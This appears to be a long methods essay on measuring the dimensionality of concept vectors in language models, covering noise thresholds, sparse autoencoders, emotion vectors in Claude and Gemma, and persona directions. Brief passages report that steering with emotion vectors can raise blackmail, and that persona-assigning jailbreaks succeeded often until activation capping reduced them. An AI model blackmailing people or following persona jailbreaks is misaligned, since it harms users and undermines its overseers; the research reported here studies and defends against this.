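Suppose 200 concept vectors form ten tight groups of 20, and the group centres have equal length and are at right angles to each other. After centring, the ten centres produce nine equal eigenvalues, so the PR, the stable rank and the count above the noise edge are all about nine. If the ten centres lay along a line, all three would be about one. Clustering can therefore raise or lower the linear measures, depending on how the centres are arranged.

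The centres don't affect the TwoNN estimate, because each vector's two nearest neighbours belong to its own group. TwoNN estimates the dimension of the scatter within a group, and that scatter might be only estimation error. Gride compares more distant neighbours, so the centres affect its estimate when its range extends beyond the group. With k = 16, it compares the distance to the 16th neighbour, which is in the same group, with the distance to the 32nd, which is in another. If the second distance is ten times the first, the estimate falls to about 0.3.

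This sudden fall distinguishes clusters from a continuous surface, but it doesn't show that the network sorts concepts into groups. A list of 20 near-synonyms for each of ten words would produce the same pattern.

### One outlier coordinate

Multiplying one noise coordinate of the running example by 30 cut the participation ratio from 76 to 4.1, but it lowered the number of components needed for 90% of the variance by only 13%, because reaching 90% still requires many of the low-variance components in the tail.

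TwoNN should change much less than the PR. A vector near the middle of the outlier coordinate's range has about 50 others within ten units along that coordinate. The outlier adds at most 100 to its squared distance from each of them, while the other coordinates add about 1,850 on average, so the nearest neighbours depend mostly on the other coordinates. If the outlier were large enough, it would determine all the distances and the TwoNN estimate would approach 1.

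A shared offset or one giant row can lower the PR in the same way. In language models, the first token is a likely cause. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that its activation becomes very large at a fixed layer in each model, such as layer 5 in Pythia 410M, whatever the text. Across models, layer-to-layer changes in the length of this activation and in the entropy of the spectrum correlated at about −0.9. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the first token's activation also becomes nearly the same for every input at that layer. If the PR collapses at the same layer for unrelated texts, it is therefore worth recalculating it without the first token before looking for an explanation in the concepts.

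### More features than coordinates

Many researchers think that a network represents far more features than it has coordinates, but uses only a few of them at a time. Covariance cannot show how many features there are. For example, if three unit vectors lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and each text activates one of them, with all three equally common, then the average is zero and the variance is 1/2 in every direction. The average and covariance are the same with five or fifty equally spaced vectors. Every method that uses only the eigenvalues therefore gives the same answer for 3, 5 and 50 features.

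The same problem arises in a large network. The covariance matrix of 4,096 coordinates has at most 4,096 non-zero eigenvalues. If 100,000 independent features had equal variance and pointed in random directions, the participation ratio (PR) would be about 3,930, and with a million features it would be about 4,080. Noise of equal variance in every coordinate would also produce a PR close to 4,096.

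With enough data, a nearest-neighbour method would instead count the features active at once. If each text activates five features to varying degrees, the activations lie on a huge number of five-dimensional sheets, and a local estimate would approach five.

Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for finding individual features. They rebuild each activation from a few vectors in a long list, or dictionary, learned during training. The researcher sets the dictionary's length beforehand, so it is not an estimate of the number of features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) used dictionaries with 32,768 or 65,536 entries for activations with 4,096 coordinates.

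Counting the entries a trained autoencoder uses does not solve the problem if some concepts are curved. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on points around a circle. With more entries, each one covered a shorter arc, and dozens of entries could reduce the training loss before the gains stopped. In a real network, an autoencoder might use entries this way instead of using them for rare features. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case where the most common feature is a curved surface and all the others are either on or off. When the gains from dividing the surface more finely shrank slowly enough, an autoencoder with 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

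They do not know whether this happens in practice. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the autoencoders stopped subdividing the surface early. Real features may well vary in strength in the same way.

Bhalla and colleagues tested how autoencoders represent curved concepts. In the ideal case, which they call capture, a small fixed group of entries spans all the straight directions that a curve or surface occupies, so a circle would need two entries. In the opposite case, different entries cover different parts of the shape. Dilution falls between the two, with many overlapping entries together representing the shape.

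Their synthetic data mix 48 shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 coordinates. Locating a point on every shape takes 78 numbers in total, and the straight directions that the shapes occupy add up to 126. The autoencoder's dictionary has 512 entries. Each of these figures is a defensible count of dimensions, but only 48 is the number of separate objects.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of autoencoder on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and examined concepts such as colours, temperatures and years. Reconstructing a concept took many more entries than the number of straight directions it occupied, an effect called dilution. For years, some entries responded to the final digit, and so were active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. The individual entries differed considerably between autoencoders, but the overall shape of a concept was very similar when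 only the entries' responses to that concept were compared. The number of entries per concept therefore depends on the autoencoder as well as the network.

A better count might treat each group of related entries as one object. Bhalla and colleagues grouped entries that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. They recovered known concepts, including temperature and colour, and found a new group for measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. Comparing the directions of the entries did not separate the groups, because entries for neighbouring parts of a curve can point in different directions. The evidence is limited, since they compared the grouping methods on only three concepts with three entries each. They also describe this kind of grouping as an unreliable workaround.

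### Reading a disagreement

Each pattern in the table has a likely cause, but also at least one alternative that the analyst should rule out.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Alternative | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR far above the number of eigenvalues over the noise edge | Noise | Many weak but real directions | Compute the PR from two halves of the texts, which cancels independent noise |
| Nearest-neighbour estimate above the PR | Noise | Real directions with very unequal variances | Thin out the points, then compare the two halves |
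| Nearest-neighbour estimate far below the linear measures | Curvature | Underestimation in high dimensions | Apply the same estimator to Gaussian points with the same covariance |
| Nearest-neighbour estimate collapses beyond a certain neighbourhood size | Clusters | Near-synonyms or repeated prompts | Remove near-duplicates and repeat |
| PR and stable rank near 1, with several eigenvalues above the edge | A dominant direction, perhaps from an offset, a giant row or an outlier coordinate | Two distant clusters | Centre the data, remove the suspect row or coordinate, and plot the leading component |
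| Widely different answers from the indices, and a count above the edge that keeps rising with more rows | A slowly decaying spectrum | Noise with unequal variances | Check which directions recur in separate halves of the texts |

The noisy circle that Adly used to test TwoNN fits the second row. TwoNN gave 18.7, but if the circle had a radius of 1, its PR would be only about 2.3. Curvature could not explain this gap, because it raises linear measures such as PR relative to local ones such as TwoNN.

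Measuring at several scales often helps, since the same number can have different causes. Recanatesi and colleagues computed the PR of a noisy spiral in neighbourhoods of increasing size. It was about 2 in the smallest neighbourhoods, where the noise spread in two directions, and about 1 in medium ones, which contained a nearly straight piece of the curve. It was 2 again once the neighbourhoods covered the whole spiral. Someone who measured only the smallest or largest neighbourhoods could mistake the spiral for a flat sheet.

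The table can be applied to the 1,036 concept vectors of Scherbakov and colleagues. These vectors have a participation ratio (PR) of 10.3, and 4 components account for half of their variance, while 46 account for 90%. Random error explains little of this long tail, because separate halves of the stories give almost the same vectors. A dominant direction explains part of the low PR, but removing it would raise the PR only to about 15. The best remaining explanation is that the spectrum decays slowly, so there is no reason to single out 4, 10 or 46 as the dimension of the collection.

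## Can the retained directions be interpreted one at a time?

After deciding how many components to keep, researchers usually look at the concepts at either end of each one and name it, for example "valence" or "arousal". In doing so, they assume that the component lies close to a real direction and that another sample of concepts would produce the same one. Both assumptions can fail even for a component that has passed a correct test against noise, because noise can turn its direction away from the true one, and a component can mix two real directions with similar variances.

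### How far noise turns a detected direction

The overlap is the squared cosine between an estimated direction and the true one. Bloemendal, Knowles and colleagues (2015), in *On the principal components of sample covariance matrices*, give its value for any spike above the detection threshold. With noise variance 1 and a total variance of ℓ along the true direction,

overlap = (1 − c/(ℓ − 1)²) / (1 + c/(ℓ − 1)).

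The numerator is zero at the threshold, where ℓ = 1 + √c, and approaches 1 for strong spikes. The denominator is the factor by which noise inflates the sample eigenvalue. The table gives the results for the running example, where c = 4.

| True variance | Overlap | Angle from the true direction | Correlation between estimated and true positions of the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.96 | 11° | 0.99 |
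| 20 | 0.82 | 25° | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 47° | 0.84 |
| 3.5 | 0.14 | 68° | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0 | 90° | 0 |

The fourth direction has a roughly even chance of passing the test against noise. Even when it passes, the estimate is about 68 degrees from the true direction, and noise makes up 86% of its squared length. If two researchers drew separate samples of 200 concepts and both detected this direction, the cosine between their estimates would be only about 0.14.

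The last column matters because researchers usually name a component by where the concepts fall along it. Exchanging rows and columns in the overlap formula gives the squared correlation between estimated and true positions, (1 − c/(ℓ − 1)²)/(1 + 1/(ℓ − 1)). The positions are more accurate than the direction here because there are only 200 positions to estimate, while the direction has 800 coordinates. The order of the concepts along the third component could therefore support a name, but steering the network with that component would add a vector that is more than half noise.

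An analyst can estimate the overlap by converting the observed eigenvalue into a true variance and putting that into the formula. An eigenvalue of 10.8 corresponds to a true variance of 6 and an overlap of 0.47. The estimate is unreliable close to the edge, where the fourth eigenvalue varies by about 0.2 from sample to sample. An eigenvalue of 9.1 gives an overlap of 0.14, but 9.3 would give 0.23 and 8.9 would give zero.

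### What happens near the threshold

The overlap formula is a limit for large matrices, and Bloemendal and colleagues prove how quickly finite matrices approach it. If the excess variance ℓ − 1 is measured in units of √c, the threshold is at 1, and directions change from hidden to detectable over a width of about K^(−1/3), where K is the smaller of n and d. In the running example this width is 0.17. The fourth direction is at 1.25, not far outside the transition, so its overlap of 0.14 is a rough average, and the overlap in an individual sample can be very different.

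Exactly at the threshold, the overlap remains random however large the matrix is. *Eigenvector distribution in the critical regime of BBP transition* (Bao and Wang, 2020) derives the overlap's distribution for complex Gaussian noise in a symmetric N × N matrix and shows that the overlap is of order N^(−1/3). For N = 800, N^(−1/3) is about 0.11, while a random direction would have an overlap of about 0.001.

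A hidden spike has no visible effect on the eigenvalues, but it does affect the eigenvectors. Bloemendal and colleagues show that the noise eigenvectors near the upper edge all align slightly with the spike's direction. For the fifth direction of the running example, their formula gives each of these eigenvectors an average overlap of 0.01 with the true direction, eight times the chance value. Because these overlaps are small and spread over many eigenvectors, they are of little use for finding a direction that isn't already known.

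Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, the density of noise eigenvalues falls to zero like a square root at the edge. Many noise eigenvalues therefore lie close to the edge, and the signal mixes with their eigenvectors, so the overlap is small just above the threshold. *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (Bocchi, Biroli and colleagues, 2026) studies matrices with fewer eigenvalues near the edge. If the density falls to zero faster than linearly there, the overlap jumps from zero to a substantial value at the threshold. In matrices of realistic size, the signal can also appear well before the theoretical threshold, but how early varies strongly from sample to sample.

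One of their two examples adds a signal to a sum of random vectors with unequal weights. The noise in a concept set might be similar if some vectors came from many more texts than others. Unlike in a concept matrix, however, the signal in their model does not enter through the rows, so the result shows only that the overlaps in the table depend on the type of noise.

Casaburi and Vivo (2026), in *Eigenvalue Crossings and Discontinuous BBP Transitions in Spiked Euclidean Random Matrices*, find a jump with another cause. The entries of their noise matrices depend on pairs of random points, for instance on the distance between them, and this geometry itself produces large eigenvalues. A signal can already dominate a lower component while the first component reflects only the geometry. As the signal strengthens, its eigenvalue becomes the largest, and the first component suddenly switches to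 the signal. Someone who compared only the first components of two data sets, one from before the switch and one from after, would wrongly conclude that the signal was absent from the earlier one.

### When two real directions have similar variances

Two strong directions can also be impossible to tell apart when their variances are nearly equal. Suppose the true variances along two perpendicular axes are λᵢ and λⱼ. The true covariance between positions on the two axes is zero, but in a sample of n concepts it is some small number e. The sample covariance matrix, restricted to this plane, is approximately

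[λᵢ e; e λⱼ],

and its eigenvectors are turned from the true axes by about e/(λᵢ − λⱼ) radians. For independent Gaussian rows, the variance of e is λᵢλⱼ/n. The expected squared rotation is therefore about

λᵢλⱼ / (n(λᵢ − λⱼ)²).

For 200 concepts and variances of 10 and 9, the formula gives a typical rotation of 38 degrees. With variances of 100 and 20, it gives 2 degrees. The formula assumes small angles, so a result above about 45 degrees means only that the data barely constrain the axes.

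In 1970, Chandler Davis and William Kahan used the same idea to prove a bound that holds for any distribution of the data. The sine of the angle between the true and estimated directions is at most the size of the error in the covariance matrix divided by a gap. The gap is the distance from the true eigenvalue to the nearest of the other estimated eigenvalues. If the gap is smaller than the error, the bound is greater than 1 and gives no information, because a sine is never greater than 1.

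The theorem also applies to several directions together, and then only the gap between the group's eigenvalues and the remaining ones matters. Suppose every other direction in the example with variances of 10 and 9 has a variance of 1. Each of the two axes then tilts towards any one of those directions by only about 1.5 degrees. If there are few such directions, the plane containing the two axes is well determined, even though the axes can turn freely within it.

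Bloemendal and colleagues prove a sharp version of this for two spikes of exactly equal variance. The two estimated directions together approximate the true plane, but their orientation within it is completely random. This is unavoidable because the variance is the same in every direction of the plane, so no particular pair of axes is the true one.

Noise rotates directions by the same mechanism, but through many small tilts instead of one large one. For the strongest direction in the running example, the squared rotations towards the 795 noise directions add up to 0.04, which is the difference between its overlap and 1.

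The formula also gives the gap an analyst should look for. With 200 concepts, the larger eigenvalue has to be about 1.5 times the smaller one to keep an axis from rotating more than about 10 degrees toward its neighbour. With 50 concepts, it has to be about 2.2 times as large.

### The emotion vectors of Claude and Gemma

Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied 171 emotion words in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion. The researchers averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards. They then averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the mean of all the emotions. They also removed the directions that accounted for half of the variance in emotionally neutral dialogues.

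The first principal component of the 171 vectors accounted for about 27% of the variance and ordered the emotions from unpleasant to pleasant. The second accounted for about 14% and seemed to represent arousal, which separates excited states from calm ones. Pleasantness and arousal are the two axes of the circumplex, a standard psychological model of emotion. Adding individual emotion vectors to the model's activations changed its behaviour and could make misconduct such as blackmail more frequent.

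In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the geometric part of the study on the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which has not been trained as an assistant. Hollowell kept the word list and prompts, had Claude write 205,200 new stories, and analysed layer 31 of 46. The human ratings in the table cover 45 of the 171 emotions.

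| Finding | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B | Hollowell's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance held by component one | about 27% | 26.7% | Replicated |
| Correlation of component one with human ratings of pleasure | 0.81 | 0.72 | Replicated |
| Variance held by component two | about 14% | 13.4% | Close match |
| Correlation of component two with human ratings of arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 | Not counted as replicated |
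| Ten clusters of emotions | Intuitive families | Similar families, different boundaries | Replicated at the level of families |
| Effects of steering | Changes behaviour | Not tested | – |

Arousal's correlation is the closest match in the table, but Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated. Hollowell also required an axis to stay stable when the number of emotions or the layer changes, and arousal failed both tests. When Hollowell recomputed the components from only the 45 rated emotions, arousal no longer lay along component two. With random sets of 27 emotions, it did not lie along component two in two-thirds of the sets, and the median correlation fell to 0.43.

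Much of this is because component three holds 11.6% of the variance, almost as much as component two. For these shares and n = 171, the rotation formula gives a rotation of about 31 degrees between components two and three, but only 6 degrees between components one and two. With 45 emotions, the rotation between components two and three rises to 60 degrees, so the data hardly constrain those two axes, while the rotation between components one and two rises only to 12 degrees.

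These angles are illustrations, because the emotions are not random draws from a population. The list also contains many near-synonyms (the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine of 0.987), so it probably holds less information than 171 independent concepts would. Even so, the formula correctly predicts which axis persists when the list changes. The similar results for Claude and Gemma are weaker evidence on this point, because both studies used the same 171 words. Any quirk of the list that turns component two towards arousal in one model could do the same in the other.

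Changes between layers follow a similar pattern. Hollowell fixed the sign of each component using anchor emotions such as "furious" and "calm". Even so, the correlation of component two with arousal was −0.28 at layer 10, 0.44 at layer 16 and −0.41 at layer 26, and it stayed clearly positive only from layer 27 on. The plane of components two and three was much steadier, as the next table shows.

| Layer | Arousal and component two (size of the correlation) | Arousal and the best combination of components two and three |
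|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 31 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

If positions on the two components are uncorrelated among the 45 emotions, the best arousal direction in the plane lies about 55 degrees from component two at layer 26 and 27 degrees from it at layer 31. The improvement between these layers therefore comes mostly from the axes rotating within the plane.

Hollowell argues that the late appearance of arousal is a real development across the layers, because component two's share of the variance stays flat while its correlation with arousal swings. But components two and three can rotate into each other when their variances are close, and a flat share for component two does not show that they are far apart. Hollowell also concludes that the network has to build arousal itself, because component two of the input embeddings has a correlation of only 0.18 with arousal.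 But arousal could already be present in the embeddings along another component.

Hollowell's two significance checks do not address the rotation either. Resampling the 45 rated emotions gave a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.80 for the arousal correlation, and none of 5,000 random reassignments of the ratings matched the observed value. Both checks hold component two fixed, so they show that this component is related to arousal but don't measure how much its direction might change with a different list of emotions.

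The refits resolve one disagreement. Hollowell writes that Sun and colleagues (2026) reported that, in three other models, one component captured valence but none captured arousal well. Sun and colleagues used 27 emotions, and with that many, no component captures arousal well in Gemma either. Fitting a direction to the arousal ratings instead recovers arousal about equally well in both studies, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.89.

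The components depend on the stories used to extract the vectors as well as on the emotion words. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, extracted vectors for the same 171 emotions from two smaller open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using stories written by each model. In all four combinations of model and stories, the correlation of component one with valence peaked between 0.72 and 0.83. The correlation of component two with arousal depended on which model wrote the stories, peaking at 0.41 and 0.45 with Gemma's stories but only 0.17 and 0.21 with Apertus's.

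Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories contain more cues about arousal. Alternatively, changing the stories may turn component two towards component three, whose correlation with arousal they do not report. Their vectors are also noisier than Hollowell's because they use nine stories per emotion instead of 1,200.

In their data, even the correlation between component one and valence dropped sharply around layer 18 of Gemma-4-E4B, although the arrangement of the emotions relative to one another changed only gradually across the layers. They conclude that the information about valence was still present. Two spaces can therefore be very similar overall even when their leading components represent different things.

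### Checking axes and subspaces

The simplest check is to split the data in half, compute the components in each half and compare them. Splitting the texts can't reveal a rotation caused by the choice of concepts, because both halves contain the same concepts. For example, two halves of Hollowell's stories would probably agree closely on component two, even though a different list of emotions moves it. Splitting the list of concepts tests for such a rotation directly.

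Splitting the list is a severe test because each half has fewer rows. In the running example, each half has 100 concepts, which raises c to 8. The expected cosines between matching directions from the two halves are then 0.92 for the first direction, 0.69 for the second and 0.26 for the third, while the fourth is no longer detectable. Two random directions in 800 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.035, so a cosine of 0.26 is good evidence that the third direction exists. It is also low enough to be equally good evidence that neither half has located that direction well.

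The bootstrap measures how much each component moves when the concepts are resampled. In each of many rounds, the analyst draws n concepts with replacement from the list of n, recomputes the components and matches them to the originals. The whole component analysis has to be redone each time to capture rotation. The method becomes unreliable near the noise edge, because a concept drawn three times counts as three separate concepts with identical values, including their noise. Near-synonyms cause a similar problem, since a resample that omits one often keeps the other.

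Principal angles compare whole subspaces. If the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the singular values of U'V are the cosines of the principal angles. Suppose two samples give the same plane, but the axes in one are turned by 40 degrees from those in the other. The cosine between matching axes is 0.77, but U'V is a pure rotation, so both of its singular values are 1 and both principal angles are zero. Because the samples agree on the plane but not on the axes, the analyst should report the plane and leave the axes unnamed.

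The squared cosines of the principal angles between two random k-dimensional subspaces of a p-dimensional space average k/p. This baseline is 0.005 for four directions among 800 coordinates and 0.16 for the three factors among 19 traits in the study of model propensities by Hunter and colleagues.

Psychologists usually compare factors by Tucker's congruence coefficient. A factor's loadings are the weights that link it to each questionnaire item, and for loadings xᵢ and yᵢ from two samples the coefficient is

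φ = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² Σyᵢ²),

which is the cosine between the two lists. By convention, 0.95 or more means that the factors are practically identical, and 0.85 to 0.94 means that they are fairly similar. The convention can mislead because the coefficient does not subtract the average loading. Two unrelated lists of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a congruence of about 0.75.

Matching also raises the coefficient, because an analyst who pairs each factor with its closest counterpart picks the highest of several chance values. Many analysts also rotate one solution towards the other before comparing them. This removes rotation within a subspace, which they might want to detect.

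A shuffled baseline estimates how much congruence the procedure produces by chance. The analyst shuffles the values within each column of one half of the data, then repeats the entire procedure, including the matching and any rotation. The congruence in the real data is informative to the extent that it exceeds the values from shuffled data.

### Five factors from 25 models

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) used congruence to decide how many factors to name. The study gave 25 language models from 17 developers a questionnaire about their own habits, such as adding disclaimers or declining requests. Each model answered every item 30 times. The factor analysis used 240 of the items and an oblimin rotation, which looks for axes on which each item loads mainly on one factor. Such rotations choose axes by the simplicity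 of the loadings, so they can sometimes separate factors with equal variances.

Parallel analysis suggested 19 factors. Contreras considered this too many, compared solutions with five to nine factors for fit, replicability and ease of interpretation, and kept five. These factors, named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity, had congruences of 0.957 to 0.976 between the first 15 runs and the last 15. In the six-factor solution, the additional factor had a congruence of 0.945, and only two of its seven items clearly supported its label.

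The sixth factor was less stable than the others, but 0.945 is hardly different from 0.957, even though the conventional limit of 0.95 falls between them. The poor match between the factor's items and its label is a better reason to drop the factor.

The high congruences are weaker evidence than they seem because both halves contain the same 25 models. Each model answers very consistently, and every factor score correlates at least 0.965 between the two halves. Factors that described only these 25 models would therefore replicate just as well. The analysis had 375 rows, 15 for each model, and the dependence between runs of the same model may also explain the 19 factors. With 240 columns, random data have a noise edge of 3.2 for 375 independent rows and 16.8 for 25. If the parallel analysis used 375 independent random rows, its baseline was far too low.

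The five factors account for 31.2% of the variance, which does not help to establish them either. If 25 models gave completely unrelated answers to 240 questions, the first five principal components would hold about 30%. (The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Contreras's also includes variation between runs.)

Contreras also ran a harder test, repeating the analysis 17 times and leaving out a different developer each time. In 13 of the 17 repetitions, every factor had a congruence of at least 0.90 with the original. But without the four OpenAI models, the congruence of the verbosity factor fell to 0.61. Contreras rotated each solution towards the original before comparing them, which may make the axes look more stable than they are. Contreras therefore does not claim that the five factors would hold for other models.

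### Fixing an axis by other means

When variance is nearly equal in all directions of a plane, choosing between them requires other information, most commonly human ratings. In Gemma, the best combination of components two and three correlates at 0.75 with arousal across the 45 rated emotions. If we treat the plane as given and the emotions as independent, the standard error of the arousal direction within the plane is about 8 degrees. The 45 ratings therefore give a more precise estimate of this direction than the variance of 171 emotions gives of component two.

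This works only if the ratings were collected independently of the components. An analyst who searches for a matching rating scale after looking at a component will usually find one. The fit should also predict ratings for emotions left out of it, because regressing ratings of 45 emotions on ten random components gives a correlation of about 0.48 by chance.

Ratings can also show that a stable axis has a misleading name. Contreras had 151 people rate samples of the 25 models' actual responses on the same five qualities. The average correlation between the models' questionnaire scores and these ratings was 0.09. For guardedness it was −0.14, even though human raters and a panel of language models agreed fairly well about which models were cautious. Only verbosity had a sizeable correlation (0.40), and its confidence interval included zero. The factors describe how the models answer questions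 about themselves, but a name such as "guardedness" suggests that they also describe how the models behave.

A good match with ratings doesn't show that the network uses the direction. Testing that requires an intervention. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* reports one for the vectors of six emotions. While Qwen3-VL processed photographs of faces, the researchers added one emotion vector to its activations. The log-probability of the matching emotion rose by 4.96 on average, and that of the other five fell by 1.43. Random vectors of the same length and vectors at right angles to the emotion vectors had almost no effect. Removing the subspace spanned by the six vectors impaired emotion recognition much more than removing a random subspace of the same size.

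These experiments give good evidence that the individual emotion vectors, and the subspace they span, affect the model's output, but they do not test principal components. If every direction in a subspace is a mixture of effective emotion vectors, pushing along any direction in it will probably change the output, so comparing one axis with random vectors cannot show that it differs from the other directions in the subspace.

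Gemma's component two should be compared with other directions in the plane of components two and three. A researcher could push the activations by the same amount along directions spaced 15 degrees apart and have people rate how agitated or calm the resulting text is, along with other qualities such as dominance. If the effect on arousal were strongest near component two, and the other qualities changed little there, that would support calling the component arousal, which its variance alone cannot do. If the effect were strongest 30 or 40 degrees away, the network would still have an arousal direction, but it would not be component two.

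## What do published claims about low-dimensional concept spaces establish?

Papers that report a low-dimensional concept space usually rely on an argument like this:

1. Each vector represents its concept.
2. The list of concepts covers the domain, such as personas or emotions.
3. A few principal components hold most of the variance among the vectors.
4. Therefore, the model represents the domain in a few dimensions.

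The first two steps are assumptions, and the third is a measurement that is usually correct. Even together, the three steps are not enough to establish the conclusion. Lu and colleagues' study of personas is a good test case because it is large, it includes steering experiments, and philosophers have already used it as a premise.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues studied how language models represent the characters they can play, and where the default helpful assistant sits among them. For each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, they combined five instructions with 240 questions to get 1,200 responses. A second language model judged whether each response played the role fully, played it while still identifying as an AI, or did not play it. For each role, they averaged the activations in a middle layer separately for the first two groups and kept every average based on at least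 ten responses. They then subtracted the mean of these role vectors and computed the principal components. They repeated the analysis with about 240 character traits.

| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% of the variance | The same for unrelated vectors of equal length | Components for 70%, traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 313 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 324 | 4 |
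| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 264 | 7 |

The first component runs from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The model's default activation lies 3% of the range from the consultant end, but well inside the range on the next nine components. The roles fall in nearly the same order along the first component in Qwen, Llama and Gemma, with correlations above 0.92. The correlations are weaker on later components. On the third, the correlation is 0.56 between Qwen and Llama and near zero between either of them and Gemma.

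For their interventions, Lu and colleagues used a different direction, the Assistant Axis, which is the default activation minus the average activation for fully played roles. Its cosine with the first component is above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model, so the two directions are less than 45 degrees apart there.

Steering away from the assistant end made all three models more likely to take on a role completely. For example, Qwen, told to act as an economist, wrote that it was born in São Paulo. Steering towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The jailbreaks tested assigned the model a persona likely to comply, and they succeeded 65 to 89% of the time without steering.

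Constant steering can damage ordinary answers, so Lu and colleagues also tried activation capping. Whenever an activation's component along the axis fell below a floor, they raised it to the floor and changed nothing else. In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

The first three components in the base version of Gemma, which has had no training as an assistant, had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the assistant version. However, the base model was reading responses that the assistant version had written. The match shows that the base model distinguishes these characters in a similar way when it reads them, but it might not produce the same range of characters itself. In Llama 3.1 70B, the default activation did not lie at either end of the first component, so this component is not always an assistant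 direction.

### Does each vector represent its concept?

An average over responses contains everything the responses share, including vocabulary and tone. Successful steering is the best evidence that a direction captures more than these, since a direction that captured only vocabulary would be unlikely to change how readily a model complies with a harmful request. But this evidence exists only for directions that someone has steered with. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they interpreted the other components mainly by inspection, and that interpreting them rigorously would require steering experiments.

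The way the vectors were built may also have strengthened the first component. The 275 roles produced 377 to 463 vectors, so at least 102 roles in Llama and 188 in Qwen appear twice, once fully played and once with the model still identifying as an AI. The difference between the two versions is closely related to being an assistant. Repeating the analysis with only the fully played roles would show how much this matters.

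A single vector may also be too simple for some concepts. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, studied 20 concepts, such as humour and moralising, in three models. For each concept, they combined five pairs of contrasting instructions with 100 questions to get 500 difference vectors, which they scaled to length 1. Differences between questions accounted for 42% of the variance in direction, differences between instruction pairs for 16%, and particular combinations of the two for the remaining 42%. They conclude that no single vector can supply the different directions that different contexts need.

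Noise alone would produce some of the 42% for questions, because averages over five vectors differ by chance. If the share for combinations is all noise, chance explains about 10 of the 42 percentage points. The percentages are also shares of the variance among the vectors, not of their squared length. For vectors of length 1, the total variance is about 1 minus their average cosine. With an average cosine of 0.6, for example, the variance would be 0.4, and differences between questions would make up only 17% of a vector's squared length.

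It is also unclear how much of this variation belongs to the concept. A joke about taxes differs from a joke about gardening, and some of that difference remains after subtracting a serious answer to the same question. For eight concepts, Robertson and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B along the direction in which the averages for different questions varied most. This did not seem to produce the concept, although the text stayed coherent. They take the result as evidence that one vector cannot capture the effect of context. It could equally mean that the largest difference between contexts has little to do with the concept.

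Context seems to affect steering. Concepts whose vectors agreed much better within a question than across questions tended to reach lower steering scores, with a correlation of −0.46. Even so, Robertson and colleagues mainly conclude that a useful single direction often exists but can take a lot of searching to find, because the best layer and strength differ between concepts. To show that a concept needs several vectors, a researcher could compute one for each type of question and test whether these steer better than the overall average vector on new questions.

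Concepts with many values, such as animals or countries, seem the least suited to being represented by a single direction. Appapogu and colleagues compared ten methods for finding such concepts in four models. Each method produced a shape in activation space, such as a line, a flat subspace or a curve. The researchers drew random points from the shape and moved the model's activations towards them. A second language model then judged whether the output was fluent, followed the instruction, mentioned the concept and covered many of its values.

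In Gemma-3-1B, flat subspaces scored 1.54 to 1.59 out of 2, and single directions scored 0.68 and 1.04. This gap doesn't by itself show that the concepts need several dimensions, because the subspaces also passed through the concept's average activation, while the single directions passed through the origin. Increasing the subspaces from 1 to 16 dimensions barely changed their scores. Random points scattered around the average, with no recovered directions, scored 1.39. Such points scored much lower in the other three models, so the recovered directions do matter there.

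The benchmark therefore does not establish how many dimensions a concept has, but it shows that location can be as important as direction. Centring removes a concept set's location before the analyst counts any dimensions.

### Does the list cover the domain?

Lu and colleagues suspect that their list of roles misses some dimensions of persona, but argue that the small number of components suggests they captured the important ones. This does not follow, because a narrower list would usually give an even smaller number. If all 275 roles had been office jobs, the analysis would probably have needed fewer components and missed more dimensions of persona.

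Their trait analysis is a better defence because it also found few components, even though it used a different kind of concept and a different way of computing vectors. The first component again separated qualities expected of an assistant, such as calm and conscientiousness, from qualities such as flippancy. However, the same language model helped write both lists, so they could have the same gaps.

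A direct test would compute the leading components from half of the roles and measure how much of the variance among the other half they explain. If four components explained 70% of the variance in the first half but only 40% in the second, the count would be specific to the roles used to fit it. A random split tests only for overfitting. Testing how well the original roles cover the range of possible roles would require a second set from another source, such as characters in novels or personas that users have requested.

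### What does a 70% cut-off leave out?

Lu and colleagues do not compare their components with any noise null. A simple one would not have overturned their result, since unrelated vectors would need hundreds of components to reach 70% of the variance, but it would have addressed how many of the discarded components are real. In Gemma, 30% of the variance lies outside the first four components, and a variance cut-off cannot separate weak personas from estimation error there. In the running example, one direction is enough to reach 70% of the variance even with all the noise removed, although there are five directions.

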